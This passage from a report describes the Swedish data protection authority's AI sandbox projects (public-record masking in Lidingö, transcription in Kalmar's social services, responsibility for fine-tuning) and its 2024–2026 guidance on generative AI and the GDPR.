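IMY found that the totals were not personal data but that the point clouds probably were, because acquaintances could probably recognise people by their clothes, build and movements. Even very brief handling of the data counts as processing. The clouds might also contain the shapes of faces, but they would not automatically count as biometric data because the algorithm was not supposed to identify anyone.

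IMY also thought the Camera Surveillance Act would probably cover the sensors and that the office would probably need a permit. The act gave special weight to certain purposes, and counting people to plan safer squares was not clearly one of them. In the project's favour, faces were harder to recognise than in ordinary camera footage, and the office planned to delete the point clouds after the analysis. The advice on permits was likely to become outdated soon, because the government had already appointed an inquiry to consider abolishing permits for public bodies.

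IMY pointed out that a sensor with a low enough resolution would fall outside the GDPR, and recommended the least detailed sensor that would work. But it noted in a footnote that the algorithm probably needs fairly clear data to tell a woman from a man.

### Public records in Lidingö

Under the Swedish constitution, anyone may ask to see an authority's official documents, and the authority must respond promptly. An official first has to go through each document and mask anything secret. Lidingö, a municipality of about 49,000 people near Stockholm, found this the most laborious part. In 2024, Lidingö and Atea, an IT company, brought the problem to the sandbox.

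They first imagined a chatbot on the municipality's website. It would use a large language model, which is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text, with access to all of the municipality's public records. During the project they saw legal and technical obstacles and settled for a tool that only suggests what to mask. IMY's *Utlämnande av allmänna handlingar med hjälp av AI* (2024) describes both versions:

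| | Full-service system | Masking service |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the documents | The system searches an index of the municipality's records | An official collects them |
| Suggesting what to mask | The system | The system |
| Deciding what to mask | An official | An official |
| Releasing the documents | The system | An official |

IMY was more concerned about the search in the larger version than about a lack of human control, since an official would decide on the masking in both versions. The municipality would have to copy its records into a separate database and process them continuously, when they would otherwise mostly stay in storage. IMY thought this could create the kind of privacy-sensitive compilation that the preparatory works to the Data Protection Act warn against.

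The public's right to see documents made this worse, because it also covers compilations that an authority does not yet have but can produce by routine measures. A powerful search tool makes more compilations routine, so it could give the public a right to request combinations of personal data that nobody had foreseen. Officials could check the results, but IMY wondered how thorough the checks would have to be and whether the system would still save time. IMY found the general rules on public access and secrecy too imprecise for these risks, and concluded that the full-service system probably lacked a legal basis for the time being.

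IMY was more positive about the masking service. A small language model at the municipality would mark direct personal data such as names, and a larger one in Atea's data centre would also look for indirect clues to a person's identity. Both models were ready-made and would not learn from the documents. The law already requires the municipality to check documents for confidential information, and IMY thought there was much to support a legal basis for the service, including for its use of sensitive data.

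IMY likened the risks to those of an official masking by hand with a digital tool, since nothing in the project suggested that quality would suffer. This comparison is perhaps too optimistic. Atea's tests, which used invented data, indicated that the service would find over 80% of the personal data that needed masking. At exactly 80%, a document with 50 such items would leave 10 for an official to find, and it would look already checked. IMY warned that officials might rely too much on the model. It recommended training them on the model's errors and having them check every document independently. It also advised an impact assessment, encryption, logging and clear rules on who is responsible for what.

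Each municipal board that used the service would probably be the controller for its own documents, even though the municipality's executive board had ordered it. Atea would probably be a processor, but would itself become responsible if it used the data to train new products.

The participants continued with SEK 1.96 million from the innovation agency Vinnova. They developed and tested the masking service by November 2025, according to Vinnova's *Right of access*, and also built a first version of a document search. Part of the original idea therefore seems to have survived. *Rätt till insyn* (Perner, 2026), a presentation from Lidingö, still describes the goal as a completely "automagic" process, but warns that automation can mask too much as well as too little.

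### Few projects and little evaluation

Eight organisations took part in the first three projects. IMY made the sandbox permanent in 2024 and planned two projects for that year, so it will directly help only a tiny share of those who might want it. The method takes a lot of work. Norway's authority received 7 to 9 million Norwegian kroner a year for its sandbox, while IMY ran its first pilot without such funding. According to its *Action plan for Sweden's AI strategy*, the Swedish government has since raised IMY's funding so that the authority can keep developing the sandbox. IMY now calls it an innovation sandbox. Its 2026 projects include transcription, fine-tuning and secure computing for connected vehicles, the last described in IMY's *Betrodda exekveringsmiljöer för uppkopplade fordon* (2026).

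Most of the benefit to others must therefore come from the published reports. The Lidingö report is probably the most useful of the three, because every Swedish municipality has to disclose documents and can apply much of the reasoning. The hospital report is harder to reuse, because its conclusion depends on the particular model and it stops at the question of secrecy. IMY also benefits, because it learns how a technology works before having to judge it in an audit.

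Participants have been positive. AI Sweden's *Regulatory Pilot Testbed* describes the first pilot as mutual learning, and Vinnova's *Forum for safety in the public space with IoT* says everyone involved in the second appreciated the format. But participants' views do not show whether the guidance led to better or more lawful systems. RISE observed the third project to evaluate the method against the EU AI Act's rules on sandboxes, but no published results are known.

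Financial supervisors have more experience with sandboxes. Finansinspektionen reports that most supervisors with a sandbox think the benefits justify the costs, but the International Monetary Fund still sees little evidence of meaningful effects on policy or markets. Finansinspektionen decided against a sandbox in 2017 and instead opened an innovation centre to answer companies' questions. Such a centre can help many more organisations than a sandbox can, though hardly in the depth the hospitals needed.

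### The sandbox required by the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or together with other countries. IMY's sandbox does not meet this requirement. It deals with data protection, whether or not a project uses AI, whereas the sandbox required by the Act is meant to help developers comply with the Act itself.

The AI Act's sandbox also offers more legal protection. Under Article 57, authorities may not fine participants for breaching the act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the guidance in good faith. The same applies to breaches of data protection law if the data protection authority was actively involved and gave guidance. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data collected for other purposes, under strict conditions, to develop AI in areas of substantial public interest such as health care. That could have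 helped a project like the hospitals', although it would not necessarily have overridden Swedish secrecy rules.

A government inquiry proposed that the Swedish Post and Telecom Authority (PTS) set up the Swedish sandbox, according to the law firm Setterwalls (2025). Other authorities that supervise AI systems would have to take part in specific projects, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The industry association TechSverige welcomed the choice of PTS but asked for sufficient resources (*En lättnadens suck inför nya AI-regler*, 2025). PTS has begun building the sandbox and has invited AI developers to answer a survey about it, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Post- och telestyrelsen News & Updates*. It is unclear whether the sandbox has opened.

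Swedish authorities have already practised applying the AI Act to hypothetical questions in a pilot run by eSam, through which they cooperate on digitalisation. The pilot finished in February 2026. eSam's *AI-regulatorisk sandlåda* (2025) shows that it left out data protection. The real sandbox cannot leave it out, because the AI Act requires the data protection authority to be involved whenever a project processes personal data. IMY expects to take part in many of the sandbox's projects.

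## IMY on generative AI and data protection, 2024–2026

In late February 2024, IMY published general guidance on the GDPR and AI for organisations outside the sandbox. A technical part explained terms such as machine learning and ways of training a model, and a legal part covered the GDPR. IMY intended to keep updating both, according to DataGuidance's *Sweden*.

The GDPR covers personal data in both the development and the use of AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Sweden* lists IMY's examples of personal data: names, personal identity numbers, IP addresses, e-mail addresses and pictures showing a person. A company that trains a model on text containing names therefore needs a legal basis, and so does an employer whose staff type customers' names into the finished system.

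Generative AI, which produces text, pictures or other content, complicates this. IMY pointed out in a presentation that users can enter personal data in a prompt (the instruction to the model) or request it in the answer, and that the model may also have learned personal data during training. An organisation can tell its staff what to type, but it can hardly know whose data a purchased model has learned.

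In June 2024, IMY (2024) wrote to Sweden's AI Commission that uncertainty arises when people cannot judge whether a new idea would work within the existing rules. It recommended a large guidance effort, but did not think guidance alone would be enough, so it also recommended faster lawmaking, for example to let organisations train AI on personal data they collected for other purposes. This partly answers those who find IMY too cautious, because IMY cannot remove obstacles in the law itself.

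### The guidelines for public bodies

In July 2024 the government asked IMY and the Agency for Digital Government (Digg) to write guidelines encouraging public bodies to use generative AI. The agencies submitted them on 21 January 2025, according to IMY's *National guidelines for generative AI in public administration are launched* (2025). Rättighetsalliansen's *Guidelines for generative AI for government agencies* counts 18 guidelines in seven areas, including copyright, ethics and procurement. IMY alone decided the data protection part, also available as IMY's *GDPR vid användning av generativ AI* (2025).

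IMY's starting point is that a public body may have a legal basis for using generative AI on personal data if this helps it perform a task assigned to it by law or government decision. The processing must be necessary, but a gain in efficiency can be enough to meet this requirement, since Swedish law requires much of the public sector to be efficient.

As in the school case, greater risks require more precise legal support. IMY sees no need to consider the legal basis further if an official wants a summary of a public report that names only its authors and the responsible decision-makers. Processing large amounts of health data, however, may require a specific law that makes the processing foreseeable.

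The school board in Skellefteå also argued that efficiency justified its processing, but the argument failed. The two positions are compatible, because the board had no exception that allowed it to process the sensitive data it used. But it is harder to tell when a language model is processing sensitive data than when a camera is recognising faces. The EU Court of Justice interprets "sensitive data" broadly for technology that can handle large amounts of information. IMY therefore warned that a public body may need an exception even if it does not intend to process sensitive data.

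### What staff may enter into a public chatbot

IMY gives no list of what staff may type into a chatbot that anyone can sign up for. It expects the employer to decide this in advance and to write it down in internal rules. Much depends on the type of account:

- Some accounts are meant for private individuals and come without a processor agreement. If employees enter personal data there for work, the employer may become the controller, and the lack of an agreement may breach the GDPR. Employers should tell staff not to use such services at work without prior approval and a proper agreement.
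- Business accounts often come with a processor agreement, which can forbid the supplier to use the data for its own purposes. The employer can then allow personal data if the terms protect them well enough. Suppliers often refuse to negotiate their standard terms, and if an employer cannot comply with the GDPR under those terms, it must do without the service.

Even in an approved service, staff should enter only the personal data that the task requires. They should also check the answers, because a model can produce false information.

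The advice on private accounts follows the same logic as the Clearview decision, in which IMY held the police responsible for an app that individual employees had started using on their own. IMY also generally considers a public body responsible when an AI system processes personal data in a way nobody foresaw. An exception may apply if the body has expressly opposed a function and clearly instructed the supplier to leave it out.

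An assistant built into office software can search the organisation's own files. If an employee has access to a folder of personnel records by mistake, the assistant may use those records in its answers. IMY therefore tells public bodies to map their information and correct their access rights before they switch on such an assistant.

IMY is more lenient about the data inside the model. It considers finding out whose data a bought model contains almost impossible for a public body, and says that informing all those people would take disproportionate effort. IMY says the body should instead publish which systems it uses, and refer people to the supplier if it cannot meet a request for access, correction or deletion. This is practical, but it does little for someone who wants the model itself corrected.

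IMY warns that a decision about an individual can count as automated even when an official formally makes it, if the official relies decisively on the AI's output. An authority that cannot sufficiently prevent bias and invented facts from harming people should choose another solution, such as a system with fixed rules. IMY recommends human review and suggests that this is easier if the model sets out its reasoning step by step. Reviewers should be careful with that advice, because the steps a model writes may not be how it reached its answer.

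### AI transcription in Kalmar's social services

In 2026 the sandbox gave IMY a chance to apply these principles to a specific service. Kalmar, a municipality of about 73,000 people, wanted AI to document conversations between social workers and the people they help. The municipality, Kalmar kommun, wrote in its impact assessment that documentation requirements were growing while qualified staff were hard to recruit and keep. It hoped to free time for social work. IMY's *Transkribering inom socialtjänsten* (2026), published in April, describes how the service would work:

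1. The social worker records the conversation and uploads the audio file.
2. A speech recognition model turns the recording into text.
3. A large language model summarises the text under headings based on the national framework for child welfare cases.
4. The social worker checks and corrects the summary, and decides what goes into the case file.

The municipality would buy a ready-made service and would not use the recordings to train it. The service was not yet in use when IMY gave its advice.

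The law requires social services to document their cases. IMY reasoned that this duty needs legal support, but that the particular technology does not. The law had to be clear and precise because the service would handle a lot of sensitive data about vulnerable people. IMY found the documentation rules detailed enough in principle. The municipality could probably rely on its legal obligation, the public interest and its exercise of official authority.

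Many of the conversations would involve sensitive data, such as a family's religion in a case of honour-related violence. The Article 9 exception that IMY considered for the hospitals also covers social care, and Swedish law lets social services process such data.

IMY also thought the processing was probably necessary. The municipality expected to spend less time on notes, send fewer social workers to meetings and miss fewer important details, and IMY saw no reason to question this. One could fairly call IMY too permissive here, since it relied on expected gains from a service that was not yet running. IMY did add that the municipality should count the time for training and review when it evaluates the gains. Another municipality, Österåkers kommun, ran its own pilot and concluded that AI transcription can be useful if it is introduced gradually and in a controlled way. Its experience largely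 matched reports from elsewhere that the benefit varies between roles and that every AI draft needs human review.

### What the human reviewer must do

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. If a child says that someone hit them, a record that the child said so is accurate even if the claim later proves false. The social worker therefore has to compare the summary with what people said in the meeting.

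IMY wanted this done as soon as possible, while the social worker still remembers the conversation, and before the summary enters the case file. The municipality aimed to finish within 72 hours, and IMY accepted that the municipality needed to keep the recording and transcript for that long, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when the social worker falls ill. The municipality also planned to read the summary to the people concerned when appropriate and let them comment. The GDPR does not require this, but IMY saw good reasons for it.

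IMY did not regard the summary as an automated decision, because it would contain no conclusions or recommendations and would be only one of several documents used to reach a decision. The municipality would need a new assessment if it later wanted the service to generate decisions.

Human review is hard to do well. IMY cited research in which radiologists relied too much on AI suggestions and missed errors, regardless of experience. It expected Kalmar's social workers to be critical at first and to become less so if the service performed well. New employees may find review especially hard because they have little practice writing such summaries themselves. IMY's remedies include training, clear routines, a place to report errors and enough time between meetings. Time may be the hardest of these to provide, since the service was bought because of a shortage of time.

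The municipality must also encrypt the data, restrict and log access, and delete files everywhere they are stored, including backups. In its risk analysis, Kalmar kommun rated an intrusion at the supplier as a high risk and planned to keep the encryption keys itself. Holding the keys protects stored files better than files in use, because a service normally has to decrypt a recording to transcribe it.

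IMY did not examine secrecy law, the public's right to see official documents or the AI Act. The municipality has to resolve these questions before it starts, and secrecy matters a great deal when a child is recorded talking about violence.

Cautious wording such as "may be necessary" is unlikely to satisfy everyone who wants to use AI. A National Board of Health and Welfare survey found that psychiatric care providers wanted clearer rules, according to Palmgren (2026) in *AI tar plats i psykiatrin*. Two months earlier, IMY (2026) had advised healthcare providers to keep human control, document their work and clarify responsibilities early, which is sound but general advice. But IMY can hardly promise that a service is lawful before it knows the contract, the access rights and how staff will use the service.

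### Who is responsible when a supplier fine-tunes a model

The 2025 guidelines left out fine-tuning (training an existing model on additional data) because few public bodies had the skills and resources for it. IMY addressed fine-tuning on 10 June 2026 in a report from a three-month pilot of a simpler "express sandbox", meant mainly for small and medium-sized organisations. The participant was Eggsplain, a Swedish company that supplies servers and AI applications. IMY's *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026) explains when such a supplier is a controller, a processor or neither.

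Whoever decides the purpose and essential means of the processing is the controller, whatever the parties call themselves. Essential means include which personal data to use, whose data they are and how long to keep them. A processor can choose practical matters such as software and working methods without becoming a controller.

In a hypothetical case, a supplier fine-tunes a language model that drafts replies to letters from the public, using 20,000 real letters that contain names and addresses.

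If the supplier decides to fine-tune the model to make a better product to sell to many municipalities, and chooses the letters and how to adapt the model, it is normally the controller for the fine-tuning. It then needs its own legal basis, must inform the people concerned and must protect the data.

A municipality might instead hire the supplier to adapt the model to the municipality's own correspondence. The municipality supplies the letters, says what the model should do better and sets the limits for training and testing, while the supplier chooses the tools. Even if the letters and the training are identical in both cases, the municipality is now normally the controller and the supplier its processor, and they need a processor agreement.

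Determining who is the controller is more complicated if the supplier later wants to offer the adapted model to others. If the supplier and the municipality decide together to develop the model further with personal data, they are probably joint controllers for that stage. If the supplier decides alone, it would probably be the controller under IMY's reasoning, provided that stage involves personal data. Whether it does depends partly on whether the model can reproduce information from the letters, which the parties cannot settle by contract.

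The same reasoning gives these usual roles for other services:

| What the supplier does | Usual role |
|---|---|
| Sells or installs a server | None |
| Moves the customer's databases or user accounts to a new server | Processor |
| Distributes another company's AI application without adapting it or handling the customer's data | None |
| Runs the system in which the customer uses personal data | Processor |
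| Analyses support cases to improve its own customer service | Controller |
| Provides a consultant who works under the customer's direction and in its systems | None |

A supplier can have several of these roles at once, because each use of personal data needs a separate assessment. The customer is normally the controller for its everyday use of the finished application.

The Swiss data law site datenrecht.ch found no surprises in the report. It noted that IMY had written nothing about legal basis or individuals' rights, and doubted whether such precise distinctions work in practice. IMY had limited the project to roles, which answers the complaint about omissions but does not help a supplier that has just learned it is a controller. The doubt about practice is more serious, because a product built for one customer can easily become one the supplier sells to everyone. Still, the parties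 can write the distinctions into a contract before training starts. The law firm Fylgia considers the guidance relevant to both suppliers and buyers (*Who is responsible for personal data when an AI model is fine-tuned?*, 2026).

A supplier that wants to reuse customers' data for its own product also has to consider whether this is compatible with the purpose for which the data were originally collected. IMY addressed this question in a December 2025 sandbox report on Familjens Jurist, a law firm that wanted to train a model with data from custody cases. The firm asked about using the data to create synthetic records. IMY noted that creating such records is itself processing under the GDPR, and that training on them may make a model less precise and representative. It therefore assessed training on the real data as well.

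### Inspections and fines

IMY chose AI in the public sector, children and young people, and crime prevention as its priorities for guidance and supervision in 2026, according to its *News in English*. In the spring it began inspecting Region Gävleborg's use of AI transcription, at about the same time as it advised another public body on the technology.

Distill Intelligence's *Latest Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten News & Updates* reports that the inspection covers security measures, organisation and the stability of the AI model, and includes a site visit. Distill Intelligence is a news aggregator and is not always accurate. For example, it reports a SEK 6 million fine on the company Sportadmin as 6 million dollars. But it lists the inspection among IMY's own announcements, which makes this report more credible. The outcome is unknown. A decision could show whether IMY is as accommodating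 towards a service in use as it was towards Kalmar's plans.

IMY is not known to have fined anyone over generative AI. The recent fines in its English news, which covers only a selection of its work, concern other matters. The largest were SEK 37 million for the pharmacy company Apoteket and SEK 8 million for its competitor Apohem, both for transferring sensitive data to Meta through a tracking tool on their websites. IMY also fined Sportadmin for poor security before a cyberattack.

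IMY also fined Miljödata SEK 1.8 million for security shortcomings. Intruders had reached records on 2.2 million people and gone unnoticed for three days, according to *Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings* (Rijo, 2026). IMY was still reviewing two municipalities and a region in October 2026. None of these cases concerned AI, but the breach suggests that Kalmar was right to worry about an intrusion at its supplier.

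### IMY's role under the AI Act

IMY is to supervise the police's live facial recognition under the AI Act, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply later than the EU first planned. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

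The police can therefore use the technology for 17 months before those duties take effect. In the meantime, IMY can supervise the police under the Criminal Data Act.

The delay gives IMY time to prepare, but it may not have much money to do so. The government has proposed an extra SEK 1 million for preparing to supervise AI systems, including those for crime prevention, according to Distill Intelligence. That would pay for roughly one full-time official for a year.
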